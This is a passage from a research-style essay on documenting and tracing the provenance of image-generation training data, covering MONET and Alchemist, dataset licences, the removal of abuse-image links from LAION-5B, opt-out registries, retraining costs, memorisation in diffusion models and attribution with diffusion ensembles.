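Recaptioning probably removes few formal copyright notices, since so few captions contain one. It more often removes ordinary credits such as "portrait by Jane Smith", which Lee and colleagues would not have counted because they searched for patterns such as the © sign. Names can also disappear before recaptioning. In the web caption for MONET's chess set, a placeholder had already replaced the designer's name.

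MONET keeps the old text next to the new captions, which is the right solution. According to its datasheet, a standard form for documenting a dataset, 81.7% of the records have an original caption. That figure probably overstates how much web text survives, because the missing 18.3% matches the combined share of the two Flickr collections, Common-Catalog and Megalith. If those are the records without original captions, then none of the Flickr photographs kept its original title, and the 81.7% includes the prompts for 13.8 million synthetic pictures. Text from the web would then survive for only about 68% of MONET.

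New captions need a record of their own, and it must include more than the name of the captioning model. Oh and colleagues treat a set of captions as the product of a source collection, a captioning model and a policy, meaning the instructions given to the model. When they changed only the instructions and kept the same model, the first 64 words of each caption contained 3.0 to 3.6 more claims that a second model could confirm in the image. They published about 490 million captions, together with hashes and the templates for their instructions. Aubin and colleagues also print their instructions, which for two of the four models were "Describe this image". Yandex captioned Alchemist with a private model.

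However, the audit of captions would not detect a missing credit, such as a photographer's name. It compares eight kinds of claim with the picture, including objects, counts, style and lighting, but none of them covers who made the picture or when.

### Synthetic pictures

MONET labels each of its 13.8 million synthetic images with the generator that made it. These images make up 13.3% of the dataset, which is also the share of records without a web address. The label lets developers exclude these images, but it covers only the last step in making them. Many started from the caption of a real photograph, but Aubin and colleagues did not record how individual images are related, so nobody can trace such an image back to the photograph.

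These synthetic images are nominally among the best-licensed in MONET. All three generators have an Apache 2.0 licence, and Aubin and colleagues chose them partly because that licence allows others to train on the output. But the licence doesn't show what data the generators were trained on, and developers of leading open-weight models generally don't disclose this. Replacing a web photograph of uncertain ownership with a synthetic image therefore exchanges uncertainty about one image for uncertainty about the generator's entire training set.

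*Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) presents TrainProVe, a method for testing whether a model was trained on images from a particular generator. Such a test can help the generator's developer show that someone trained a model on its images, but it can't identify the photographers whose work the generator itself was trained on.

Unlabeled AI-generated images are another problem. None of the filters that Startsev and colleagues list for Yandex's Alchemist specifically removes them, although the scoring prompt includes the keywords "AI-generated" and "midjourney". A pool of 10 billion web images very likely contains some, and the published records don't show whether any reached the final 3,350 images.

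### Fine-tuned and merged models

A fine-tuned model has at least two training sets, often from different developers. Yandex's page for *BAGEL-7B-MoT Alchemist* identifies both the base model, from ByteDance, and the dataset Yandex used to tune it. This is good practice, but it documents only the last few thousand images in detail. For the earlier training data, readers depend on what ByteDance has published. If someone tunes the model again and doesn't name Yandex's version, the new model's record won't show that Alchemist was used.

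People who publish a LoRA have a practical reason to name the base model, because the small file of added weights doesn't work without it. That reason disappears once someone adds those weights to the base model and publishes the result as a single file.

Merging loses even more information. In its simplest form, a merged model's weights are an average of two other models' weights:

$$\theta=\lambda\,\theta_1+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_2$$

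Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of the two models, and $\lambda$ is the share of the first. If a weight is 0.6 in one model and 0.2 in the other, an equal mix gives 0.4, but so does an equal mix of 0.5 and 0.3, so no one can tell from the merged file alone which models went into it. Someone who suspected two particular models could test whether a mix of them fits, but only if both were still available. A dependable record exists only if the person who merges the models writes one down.

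### What MONET's licences cover

MONET lists a licence for each of its sources, which is more than most collections do. But the licences apply to different things.

| Source | Images in MONET | Licence listed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 46.3M | CC-BY-4.0 | The list of links and captions |
| COYO | 18.5M | CC-BY-4.0 | Presumably also the list |
| Common-Catalog | 11.0M | CC-BY-4.0 | The photographs |
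| Megalith | 8.0M | MIT (metadata) | The metadata |
| Conceptual-12M | 6.2M | Google (permissive) | Presumably the list |
| Three image generators | 13.8M | Apache 2.0 | The generators, which Aubin and colleagues take to include their output |

The entries marked "presumably" follow from the fact that a company that collects links to other people's photographs can't license those photographs. On this reading, the listed licences don't cover the roughly 71 million images from LAION, COYO and Conceptual-12M, which make up 68% of MONET. Only the entry for Megalith explicitly distinguishes the licence for the links from the rights to the images. The table may also omit that the rights to Megalith's images have been waived, since Oh and colleagues call the collection "Megalith-CC0", and CC0 is a waiver of rights.

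Jasper's descriptions of MONET differ in how careful they are, and the paper's is the accurate one. In it, Aubin and colleagues write that they do not own the web data, that their filters against stock agencies are "not a representation of legal clearance", and that users must do their own checks. Their launch post calls MONET "commercially licensed", and Jasper Research's project page describes the source datasets as having a permissive licence. Someone who reads only the post could easily conclude that all the photographs are free for commercial use.

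But even the paper's datasheet mistakenly answers "No" to the question of whether third parties have imposed any restrictions on the data. "Unknown for most images" would have been a better answer. The images in LAION's list remain under copyright, and Lee and colleagues found that a third of the images from CommonPool's top domains came from sites that allow only personal, research or non-commercial use. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, so similar terms probably apply to many of MONET's images.

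### Small sets, little disclosure

Researching the origin of every image by hand is feasible for small fine-tuning sets but not for web-scale collections. At ten minutes per image, one person working full-time would need more than 8,000 years for MONET's roughly 100 million images, about 14 weeks for Alchemist's 3,350, and about eight weeks for Emu's 2,000. Emu's annotators had already looked at each image closely enough to write a caption for it. Developers usually disclose less about these small sets than about the web collections, even though the small sets have a large influence on how a model's pictures look.

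Startsev and colleagues themselves complain that developers often give too little detail about the internal datasets they use for fine-tuning. They name Emu, PixArt-α, Kolors, SANA and YaART as models fine-tuned on internal datasets. YaART is Yandex's own generator, and Sergey Kastryulin, who co-wrote Alchemist, also led the YaART paper.

Alchemist is a real improvement. Yandex published a key, a link and a prompt for each of the 3,350 images, so anyone can look at those that are still online. The paper also gives the technical-quality cut-off (0.71 on TOPIQ) and the full scoring prompt. But Yandex describes the starting pool only as about 10 billion images from web-scraped sources, so outsiders can't see which images were rejected or whether a few websites supplied most of the pool. The published fields don't include the image's creator, the address of the page it came from or its original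 caption. Yandex says the dataset has an open licence, which raises the same problem as MONET's licences.

Dai and colleagues explained who chose the images for Emu, in what order and by which photographic criteria, but they never published the images. Alchemist's images are public, but the human judgements behind their selection are not. Publishing the 1,000 images that Yandex's team sorted by hand, with their labels, would reveal more about the team's taste than the final selection does.

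Developers of other models have disclosed widely varying amounts about their training data. Taylor and colleagues quote the model card's description of the data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and Aubin and colleagues give the figures for Qwen-Image.

| Model | What is known about pre-training data | What is known about images chosen for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | LAION's English set (2.32 billion pairs) and its high-resolution selection (170 million) | Selections by aesthetic score, including LAION-Aesthetics 5+ (600 million), a public list |
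| PixArt-α (2023) | ImageNet (1 million) and SAM (10 million) | 14 million images; Startsev and colleagues count its fine-tuning data as internal |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data" | Startsev and colleagues could only guess that an earlier fine-tuning stage existed |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | Shares by subject, such as 27.4% design and 12.9% people | Annotators chose "clear, rich in detail, bright, and photorealistic" images |
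| Jasper's MONET model (2026) | 103.8 million published pairs, each with its source dataset | No separate set |
| Krea 2 | No AI-generated images; aesthetic scores excluded only extremely poor ones | A small, hand-picked set |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein (2026) | A general account of what images, video and audio contribute | Released as a base for others to fine-tune |

In 2022 a photographer could search the list of images used to train Stable Diffusion for a particular picture, but two years later the model card for a newer version gave only one vague sentence about the training data. The breakdown of Qwen-Image's training data by subject shows what kinds of images were used, but not where they came from. The reports on Z-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0 describe how the teams carried out the later training stages, which is useful mainly to developers who want to copy the method. Knowing the total number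 of images a developer used doesn't help identify whose pictures they were.

Taylor and colleagues suspect that developers became secretive because of the scrutiny of LAION and the companies that used its data. This would help explain why small sets are the least disclosed. A photographer could look through 2,000 pictures in an afternoon and recognise one, whereas few people will search through a billion links. The choice of images is also a trade secret that a competitor could copy cheaply. Both are understandable reasons for a company to withhold the images, but neither concerns the difficulty of keeping records.

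### A record for a selected set

Documentation usually starts with the datasheet, a list of questions that Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). The questions cover why someone made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what others may use it for and who maintains it. MONET's datasheet follows this template, and some of its answers are candid, including the statement that Jasper did not get consent from the people in the pictures.

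A datasheet answers each question once for the whole dataset, which is too coarse for a selected set. The template also makes it easy to overlook the people whose taste shaped the selection. Aubin and colleagues answer the question about who took part in collecting the data by mentioning their own staff and about ten annotators who voted on captions. They leave out the contest voters and volunteers whose ratings trained the aesthetic predictor, although a cut-off on the predictor's scores helped to eliminate 97% of the web images.

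The Data Provenance Initiative, a research effort that audits AI training data, supplies more detailed categories. Lee and colleagues used categories from one of its studies, by Longpre and colleagues, to classify websites by licence type and whether they allow scraping. They also recorded what each site's robots.txt file permits. Longpre and colleagues found that a site's terms and its robots.txt file can contradict each other, so a good record would include both, with dates.

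A record for a selected set could combine these elements with an account of how the images were selected. The example below uses the Toronto photograph. Its title, maker, platform, licence and cropping come from the credit given by Oh and colleagues, and everything else is invented.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Addresses of the file and its Flickr page, both visited on 3 March 2026; hash of the file |
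| Original text | "Toronto: Riverdale farm", with the full description from the page |
| Maker | The City of Toronto, according to the page; photographer not named |
| Terms of use | CC BY 2.0 for this photograph, read on the same day; site terms and robots.txt saved |
| Other copies | Two, on a travel blog and a wallpaper site; addresses kept |
| Changes | Cropped; not enlarged or retouched |
| Training caption | "A farmyard in the middle of a city", written by an employee who had seen the title |
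| Candidate pool | 40,000 Flickr photographs; list published |
| Chosen by | Three paid photo editors, based in Canada, Kenya and Japan; two voted for it |
| Criteria | Sharp subject, believable colours, an ordinary place |
| Objection | The third editor found the light flat |
| Automatic score | 5.4 on the LAION Aesthetics Predictor V2; not used in the selection |
| Use in training | Fine-tuning only, about 480 passes |

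The wording "according to the page" matters because people upload pictures that aren't theirs. Lee and colleagues had to assume that whoever puts an image on a page respects its copyright, but this is often false. A record can preserve the evidence for a claim so that others can check it, even though it can't settle who owns the picture.

The fields about the editors give their role and location but not their names, which protects them from complaints about individual choices. Noting the objection takes a few seconds and preserves a disagreement that an average score would hide. A set-level page could add a sample of rejected pictures, since "believable colours" is hard to interpret without seeing which colours the editors turned down.

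Ten minutes per picture is probably enough to find the source when the page still exists, but too little when few leads remain. In that case the entry should read "unknown", and the developer can decide whether to use the picture anyway. A selected set could use Croissant, the machine-readable format for describing datasets in which Oh and colleagues published their captions' metadata. The page for a fine-tuned model would then need to give the base model's exact version and a hash of the record. For a merged model, it would list every parent and its share of the merge.

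## Removing images after a dataset is released

A provenance record is most useful when someone wants an image removed. The best-documented removal from a web-scale dataset began when researchers found links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. LAION took eight months to publish a cleaned version, and copies of the original still circulate.

### How Stanford found the links

The Stanford Internet Observatory began checking LAION-5B for child sexual abuse images in September 2023 after an outside tip. The search, described in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), combined several kinds of matching because US law bars most institutions from viewing such images. The main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image from a web address, computes a perceptual hash and compares it with hashes of known abuse images. By default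 it accepts about five addresses a second. Checking all 5.85 billion links at that speed would have taken 37 years, so the team had to narrow the search.

In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel described the steps:

1. The team sent PhotoDNA the addresses that LAION's own safety classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe.
2. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could view the images and reject false matches.
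3. It used the embeddings of confirmed images to find similar entries in the dataset. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
4. A classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn looked for abuse images that no database contained yet, and the Canadian centre checked the highest-scoring ones.
5. The team compared the exact file hashes in LAION's metadata with a US database of known material.

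The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The Stanford report calls its count a "significant undercount". About 30% of the addresses the team checked were already dead, and hash databases contain only known images. Thiel said his gut feeling was that the true number might be two to five times as high.

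### The cleaned version

LAION (2023) withdrew its datasets on 19 December, the day before Stanford published the report. Thiel pointed out that deleting a few thousand links and publishing the rest would have been dangerous, because anyone could compare the two versions to get a list of the deleted links.

LAION released Re-LAION-5B in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched known child sexual abuse material. These included all 1,008 links that Stanford had validated. To find them, LAION used 16.2 million hashes of known material from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and another 3,114 from David Thiel of Stanford. It compared these with hashes of its own images, which it had computed in early 2023 to detect replaced files, so it didn't need to open any links. The matches from the three lists add up to 2,861, more than the number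 of links removed, presumably because the lists overlap. LAION also removed any links that matched 399 reported by Human Rights Watch, some of which led to private information about children.

LAION then removed millions of other entries with high scores from its safety classifier. One version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million entries and a stricter one about 176 million, so the 2,236 links to suspected abuse images are hidden among them. Anyone with an old copy can delete every entry missing from the new list without learning which ones were those links.

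The number of links to potential abuse material known to LAION's partners could exceed 2,236, the figure LAION calls an upper bound, because almost all the matching used exact hashes, which miss resized or recompressed copies. The hash lists also can't include images that no organisation has found yet. But many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by 2024, so fewer may still have led to an image.

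### Old copies and trained models

LAION can correct the data it controls, but it says in its FAQ that it cannot act on past releases that circulate via torrents, which share files directly between users' computers. Such copies can stay available for years. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found abuse images in another dataset that had been available on a torrent website since June 2019.

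Derived datasets need a separate correction. LAION filters its new subsets by the stricter Re-LAION rule, but a copy of LAION-Aesthetics downloaded in 2022 doesn't change unless its holder compares it with Re-LAION and deletes any links that were removed. Someone who has also downloaded the images must delete the corresponding files, any latents computed from them and the backups. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford advised people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or work with intermediaries to clean them.

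Cleaning the data also leaves trained models unchanged. Thiel said most of the harm came from the models and estimated that thousands of them derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The Stanford report recommended ending distribution of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, where feasible. By September 2024 the company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal made the original harder to find but did not affect copies people had already downloaded or fine-tuned.

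### MONET's 1.29 million missing pairs

MONET is an example of a derived dataset that adopted removals made to its source. Aubin and colleagues kept a LAION pair only if it also appeared in the stricter English version of Re-LAION. This filter removed 1.29 million pairs before MONET's first release.

Most of the 1.29 million images were probably adult images or harmless pictures with a high safety score, rather than illegal images. LAION's hash matching for illegal images found at most 1,257 matches in its entire English set, which would be less than 0.1% of the 1.29 million even if all of them had reached this stage of MONET's filtering. Some of the 1.29 million may be missing for unrelated reasons, since LAION's published total for Re-LAION-5B is roughly 100 million pairs lower than its removal figures imply.

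MONET could still contain known abuse images, because the check covered only pairs from LAION. COYO also came from Common Crawl and can contain the same pictures. MONET's safety classifiers may catch these, but comparing hashes of all the source images with the child-safety organisations' lists would be a more direct test.

Unlike LAION-5B, MONET includes the image files, so a photographer who deletes a picture from a website doesn't remove it from MONET. Jasper promises to honour reasonable removal requests from people shown in the images, but only in the latest version. Older versions stay online so that researchers can repeat experiments, and anyone can still download a removed image from them. Jasper could keep the old lists and hashes for reference while deleting the image from every version.

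### Registries and signals

Creators often want their work removed because they object to its use for training. LAION accepts removal requests about personal data but refuses those based on copyright, arguing that its lists contain only links and that research exemptions cover its work. 404 Media reports that when a German stock photographer asked LAION in 2023 to exclude some photographs, LAION replied with an invoice for $979.

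Other organisations have therefore built ways to opt out. Spawning runs a Do Not Train Registry, which developers can check before training. By March 2023 it had collected opt-outs for 80 million artworks in LAION-5B, according to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023). People had registered only about 40,000 individually, and the rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as Shutterstock.

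Stability AI (2023) told the US House of Representatives that it would honour opt-outs in future releases of Stable Diffusion. Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* reports that Stability AI removed the registered images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Cascade. This is the clearest known case of developers using the registry, but Spawning is Stability AI's partner, and outsiders would need the list of training images to check its report.

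The effect on the models is also unknown. The 80 million artworks are about 1.4% of LAION-5B, and the CommonCanvas experiments suggest that removing that share at random would hardly matter. But sites where artists show their work are especially common in the highest-scoring LAION subset, so opt-outs could remove a much larger share of the images a developer wants for fine-tuning.

Website owners can also use signals that software reads automatically. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news media standards body IPTC, lists at least ten such mechanisms, including site-wide files and metadata inside images. Publishers adopt them unevenly, and the signals on one site can contradict each other.

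A site may block AI crawlers by name without blocking the program that downloads the images. Lee and colleagues found that 93% of images on sites whose robots.txt file mentions OpenAI's crawler were on sites that block it completely. Among images on sites with a rule for all programs, only 3.9% were on sites that use that rule to block everything. Someone who downloads CommonPool with a program that gives no name can therefore collect images from many sites that tried to keep AI developers out.

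Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* argues for registering individual media files and checking opt-out signals at the time of training. This catches opt-outs made after a dataset's release, which a check during the original crawl would miss. It doesn't help people who don't know that a dataset includes their work, so Lee and colleagues prefer an opt-in system. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) adds that poor documentation makes it hard for creators to find out whether a developer has used their work.

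### The same picture at another address

Opting out by web address removes only the entry for that address, and the same image may be listed under others. In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) found that roughly 700 million images, about a third of LAION's English set, were duplicates. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) also found the same images at different addresses in that set. If the dataset lists an illustration from the artist's website, a shop, a blog and Pinterest, removing the entry for the artist's website leaves three copies.

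Deduplication can make opt-outs by URL even less reliable. If only a shop's copy of an artist's picture stays in the dataset, an opt-out that lists the URL of the artist's own copy matches nothing, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the picture isn't there.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, respondents to a UK government consultation warned that opting out across many platforms and copies would be impossible at scale. Searching by picture would reduce that burden. An artist could submit an illustration once, and a program could look for exact copies by file hash, resized copies by perceptual hash and cropped copies by SSCD embedding. MONET already includes perceptual hashes and SSCD embeddings for its images. Both methods produce false matches, so a person should check uncertain cases before anything is deleted.

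### What removal would cost

For a small selected set, a developer could carry out removals routinely. The record for each image would need a permanent identifier, the file's hash, a perceptual hash, an SSCD embedding and a list of the training runs that used the image. An SSCD embedding takes about 2 kilobytes, so the embeddings for all 3,350 images in Alchemist would fit in 7 megabytes. When a valid request arrives, the developer would:

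1. search the selected set and the pre-training set for the picture and its copies;
2. delete the matches and put their hashes on a block list, so that a later crawl doesn't add them again;
3. repeat the fine-tuning from the saved pre-trained model;
4. publish the new weights with a version number and withdraw the old ones.

The saving comes from the third step. The table compares CompVis's training of Stable Diffusion 1 with Yandex's tuning of version 1.5 on Alchemist. It uses an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and does not adjust for differences between processors.

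| | Repeat pre-training | Repeat fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 150,000 GPU-hours | 12 GPU-hours |
| Cost of one run | $300,000 | $24 |
| Monthly runs for a year | $3.6 million | $288 |

On these figures, pre-training costs 12,500 times as much as fine-tuning. A developer could collect removal requests and repeat the fine-tuning every month, but no one would repeat pre-training to remove a single photograph. Testing the new model would add to both costs.

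Repeating the fine-tuning without the image removes its influence only if the image was not also in the pre-training data. Selected images often come from the same web pool, so the developer must search both sets. If the image is in both, the developer could still remove it from the selected set, where the model may have trained on it hundreds of times, and leave it out of the next pre-training run. This would reduce the image's influence but not eliminate it.

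A log of which images each training stage used could also make some larger removals practical. The last stage of Stable Diffusion 1 took 19% of the training steps. If an image was used only in that stage, the developer could retrain without it from the previous saved version in roughly 29,000 GPU-hours, assuming every step uses the same compute.

### Removing a concept from the weights

Developers can also try to edit a finished model so that it no longer draws a particular character, style or kind of scene. This takes less compute than pre-training again, but it targets a whole concept rather than a single image. A photographer who wants one picture of a lighthouse removed doesn't need the model to stop drawing lighthouses, and a model that no longer responds to the word "lighthouse" may still contain what it learned from the photograph.

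Deleting the obvious sources of a concept and retraining the model may not remove the concept completely. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that the CommonCanvas model could draw Spider-Man after training only on openly licensed photographs. The Stanford report similarly distinguishes between the influence of abuse images in the training data and a model's ability to combine concepts it learned elsewhere.

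Users of an open model can also reverse edits to its weights. A few examples were enough to teach art styles to the model in *Opt-In Art*, so restoring a style a developer has removed is probably no harder. Editing the weights may be useful for limiting what a hosted service generates, since its users can't change the model. It is weak protection for a model that anyone can download, and people who already have the old weights can keep using them.

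## Whether a generated image can be traced to its sources

Someone who says a generated image came from their photograph could mean three things. The image may resemble the photograph. The model may be able to reproduce the photograph, whatever this image looks like. Or the image may depend on the photograph; that is, a model trained without it would have produced something else.

Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others. Two people can take nearly the same picture of a famous lighthouse, so a generated picture may resemble a photograph that was never in the training data. A model can also reproduce a photograph almost exactly without depending on any single copy of it, if the training set held fifty copies and forty-nine would have had the same effect.

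### Copies from early models

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed that Stable Diffusion had memorised some of its training images. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) summarises the experiment. Carlini's team generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images. When at least 10 of the 500 pictures for a caption were nearly identical, the team compared those pictures with the training data. Among the 175 million pictures, it found copies of 94 training images by a strict measure of distance, and of 109 when people judged by eye.

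That is about one in 3,200 of the images most likely to be memorised, so the rate for ordinary images was presumably lower. But for the captions that produced copies, at least 2% of the generated pictures were near-identical, so a user who typed one of those captions could have got a copy within a few dozen attempts.

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, found that captions contribute to copying about as much as duplicate images do. Copying was common in models trained with captions and often absent in models trained without them. A caption that fits only one image probably helps the model retrieve that image. *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) supports this with a test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned on 10,000 random LAION images. Replacing the captions with general five-word ones improved the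 replication score by 32%.

Somepalli's team proposed varying the captions during training. MONET's four captions per image do this.

### When similarity counts as copying

Researchers usually call a generated image a copy if its similarity to a training image passes a threshold. MemBench, a common benchmark, sets the threshold at an SSCD similarity of 0.5. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) argues that no threshold means much until someone has measured how similar images are when no copying took place.

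In a first attempt to detect memorisation, researchers generated pictures from the captions of 2,365 training images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had not memorised, and checked whether each picture was closer to its own source than to random images. This test wrongly reported 596 of the sources as memorised. A caption describes its source image, so any picture that follows the caption will tend to look like that image.

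Majhi and Bagchi then took 61 images that MemBench lists as memorised and measured the typical similarity between each image and the pictures generated from its trigger prompts. They did the same for 300 control images, using pictures generated from their captions. Of the 61 images, 36 stood out from the controls, with the test set so that at most 5% of such findings should be false on average. Using the highest similarity instead of the typical one raised the count to about 46, because some images are copied only occasionally.

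An artist who finds a generated picture that resembles their work could use the same approach. They could generate pictures from descriptions of comparable works that were not in the training data to see how much similarity the description alone produces.

### What newer models reproduce

*You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces a whole image, from template memorisation, in which it reproduces the composition but varies the details. Sharma and Martiniani give an example of template memorisation from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Online shops paste different artworks into the same stock photograph of a room, and the model reproduces the furniture but changes the picture on the wall.

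Stable Diffusion 2 copies templates too. Majhi and Bagchi took prompts known to trigger copying in that model and used the captions to find 164 possible source images. None of these stood out as the source of the pictures generated from its own prompt, yet 1,184 of the 1,576 pictures copied some image among the 164. Comparing each picture only with the image whose caption was used as its prompt would have missed all of this copying. There is less evidence for SDXL. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) reports fine-tuning SDXL on 51 image-caption pairs to create examples because verified ones are so scarce.

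Checks on whole images also miss partial copies. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures copying region by region and finds it more widespread than earlier tests suggested. A fabric designer might care more about a copied pattern than about an exact copy of a catalogue photograph. Deduplication may not prevent such copying. *Low Resource Reconstruction Attacks Through Benign Prompts* (2025) notes that some online platforms show the same product or design in many pictures that differ in angle, background or lighting, and that duplicate detectors don't always flag them. A model can therefore train on one design many times even after deduplication.

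Newer models can memorise content without copying a file, and faces are a clear example. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions each of SDXL and FLUX.1 with the names of 1,269 public figures, generating four pictures per name and comparing the faces with a real photograph of the person. In every model, more famous people tended to be more recognisable, with correlations between fame and likeness of 0.36 to 0.53.

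The researchers also built a test that needs no photograph. The four pictures a model generates from a name tend to show the same person if it has learned that person's face, and four different people if it hasn't. Combined with a second measure, the test distinguished the better-known names from invented, similar-sounding ones with 90% accuracy for SDXL and 83% for FLUX.1 dev. For the least famous tenth, it did about as well as guessing. A model probably learns a famous face from thousands of photographs, so it can reproduce the person even though no single photographer could show that their picture was needed.

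Memorised images are also hard to remove after training. *Finding DoRI* (2026) reports that pruning the weights thought to hold an image stops the known prompt from producing it, but small changes to the prompt's embedding can bring the image back.

### Diffusion ensembles

Testing whether a picture depends on a training image requires a model trained without that image, but otherwise in the same way. Retraining for every image is impossible at any useful scale. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, avoid it by building a model out of parts that can be switched off. They call it a diffusion ensemble, and it works as follows:

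1. Each unit of training data gets a code, a string of 0s and 1s. A unit can be one image, all images of one person or all works by one artist. The codes are all different but contain the same number of 1s.
2. The researchers train several diffusion models separately. The first model trains only on units with a 1 in the first position of their code, the second on units with a 1 in the second position, and so on.
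3. To generate a picture, the program averages the predictions of all the models at each denoising step.
4. To remove a unit, the program switches off every model that trained on it and generates the picture again from the same starting noise.

With four models and two 1s per code, six units can have different codes. Suppose image A has the code 1100. Removing it switches off models 1 and 2. The other five codes are 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. Each has a 1 in position 3 or 4, so at least one remaining model has trained on each of the other images, and only image A loses all its influence.

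The number of possible codes grows very quickly. With $n$ models and half of the positions set to 1, there are

$$\binom{n}{n/2}$$

codes, which is 6 for four models and 705,432 for 22. The ensembles that Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, described in a preprint had 22 or 24 models, each trained on about half the data. For 50,000 images, 22 training runs therefore replace 50,000.

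The researchers then measure how much any single removal can change a picture. If $y$ is the original and $y_{-i}$ is the picture generated without unit $i$, the counterfactual radius is

$$\mathrm{CR}(y)=\max_i\, d(y,\,y_{-i})$$

where $d$ is a distance between images, computed from pixels or from embeddings. If the most influential artist changes the picture by a distance of 40 and all the others change it by less than 5, the radius is 40. A small radius means that the picture would have come out almost the same without any one of the units.

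An ensemble is only useful for this purpose if it generates images about as well as an ordinary model. Dai and Gifford trained 24 conventional diffusion models on the same datasets as their 24 ensembles and compared their FID scores. The scores rarely differed by much more than a factor of two. The ensembles did relatively worse on small datasets, where their images were blurry, and better on large ones.

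### Attribution decay

The 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, small photographs, celebrity portraits and paintings. The average radius was smaller for ensembles trained on more images, which Dai and Gifford call attribution decay. Dataset size explained 85% of the variation in radius (on logarithmic scales) when they measured distance in pixels, and 59% when they used embeddings.

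Several checks make it unlikely that the method created the pattern. The researchers trained 1,282 ordinary models on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits, leaving out one image each time, and the radius again fell as the set grew. It also fell in models that take text prompts when the training set grew from 712 to 162,770 celebrity portraits. The radius fell even when every removal took out the same share of the data, 1/96 (about 3 images of 256 or 85 of 8,192), so the decay is not simply a result of one image being a smaller fraction of a larger set.

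Dai and Gifford also tested the common practice of attributing a picture to the training image it most resembles. If removing that image leaves the new picture still closest to it, the attribution must have been wrong. Pictures can shift for other reasons, so they correct for this:

$$\text{false attribution rate}\approx\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is how often the attribution stays the same after removing the supposed source, and $p_2$ is how often it stays the same after removing a random other unit. If these were 60% and 80%, about 75% of the attributions would be false. The rate of false attributions rose with dataset size. An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture closest to *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting with two possible painters. Removing everything by one of them, Robert Campin, changed the picture significantly. With 50,000 artworks, another picture was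 closest to a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work barely changed the generated picture.

This is strong evidence that, as datasets grow, resemblance to a training image becomes a less reliable sign that a generated image depended on it. The evidence about artists is weaker than the evidence about single images because it comes from only two ensembles. According to the preprint, one was trained on faces in museum art and the other on paintings in general, so they differed in the type of art as well as the number of works.

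### How far the finding reaches

Dai and Gifford conclude that attribution is "practically impossible on contemporary generative diffusion models". Their largest ensemble was trained on 162,770 images, while MONET has more than 600 times as many and LAION-5B about 36,000 times as many. In the preprint, they extended the fitted curve to 100 million images and got a radius too small to notice. It is plausible that the radius shrinks as datasets grow, but nobody has measured the curve at that size. Web collections also contain heavily duplicated pictures and captions that fit only one image, which mattered much less in the research datasets.

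Even models trained on a billion images produce near-identical copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million. An average over random pictures hides such cases. A prompt with a celebrity's name is another likely exception. A model trained without any photographs of that person could hardly draw the right face, so the picture depends on those photographs as a group.

The ensemble itself could distort the results in two ways. First, about half of its models never trained on a given image, and averaging in their predictions probably weakens the influence of a memorised picture, so an ordinary model might depend on single images more than an ensemble does. Second, switching off half the models changes a picture even when the removed data is irrelevant, which works against the researchers' conclusion. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Dai and Gifford, 2023) reported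 that, in an early version of the method, removing an unrelated digit changed the digit the ensemble drew in 43% of cases, compared with 93% for removing the digit itself. The retrained models avoid both problems, but only for small sets of simple images.

A more basic limit is that every experiment removes one unit at a time. If a model would draw a certain poster with any one of fifty copies in its data, removing any single copy has no effect, so the fifty effects add up to zero, even though the model could not draw the poster if all fifty were removed. *Guda* (2026), which covers attribution to whole groups such as a style or a type of object, makes the general point that a group's effect is not simply the sum of the effects of its single images. Duplicates can therefore make a picture easier to reproduce but harder to attribute. Dai and Gifford suspect for this reason that deduplication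 would improve attribution.

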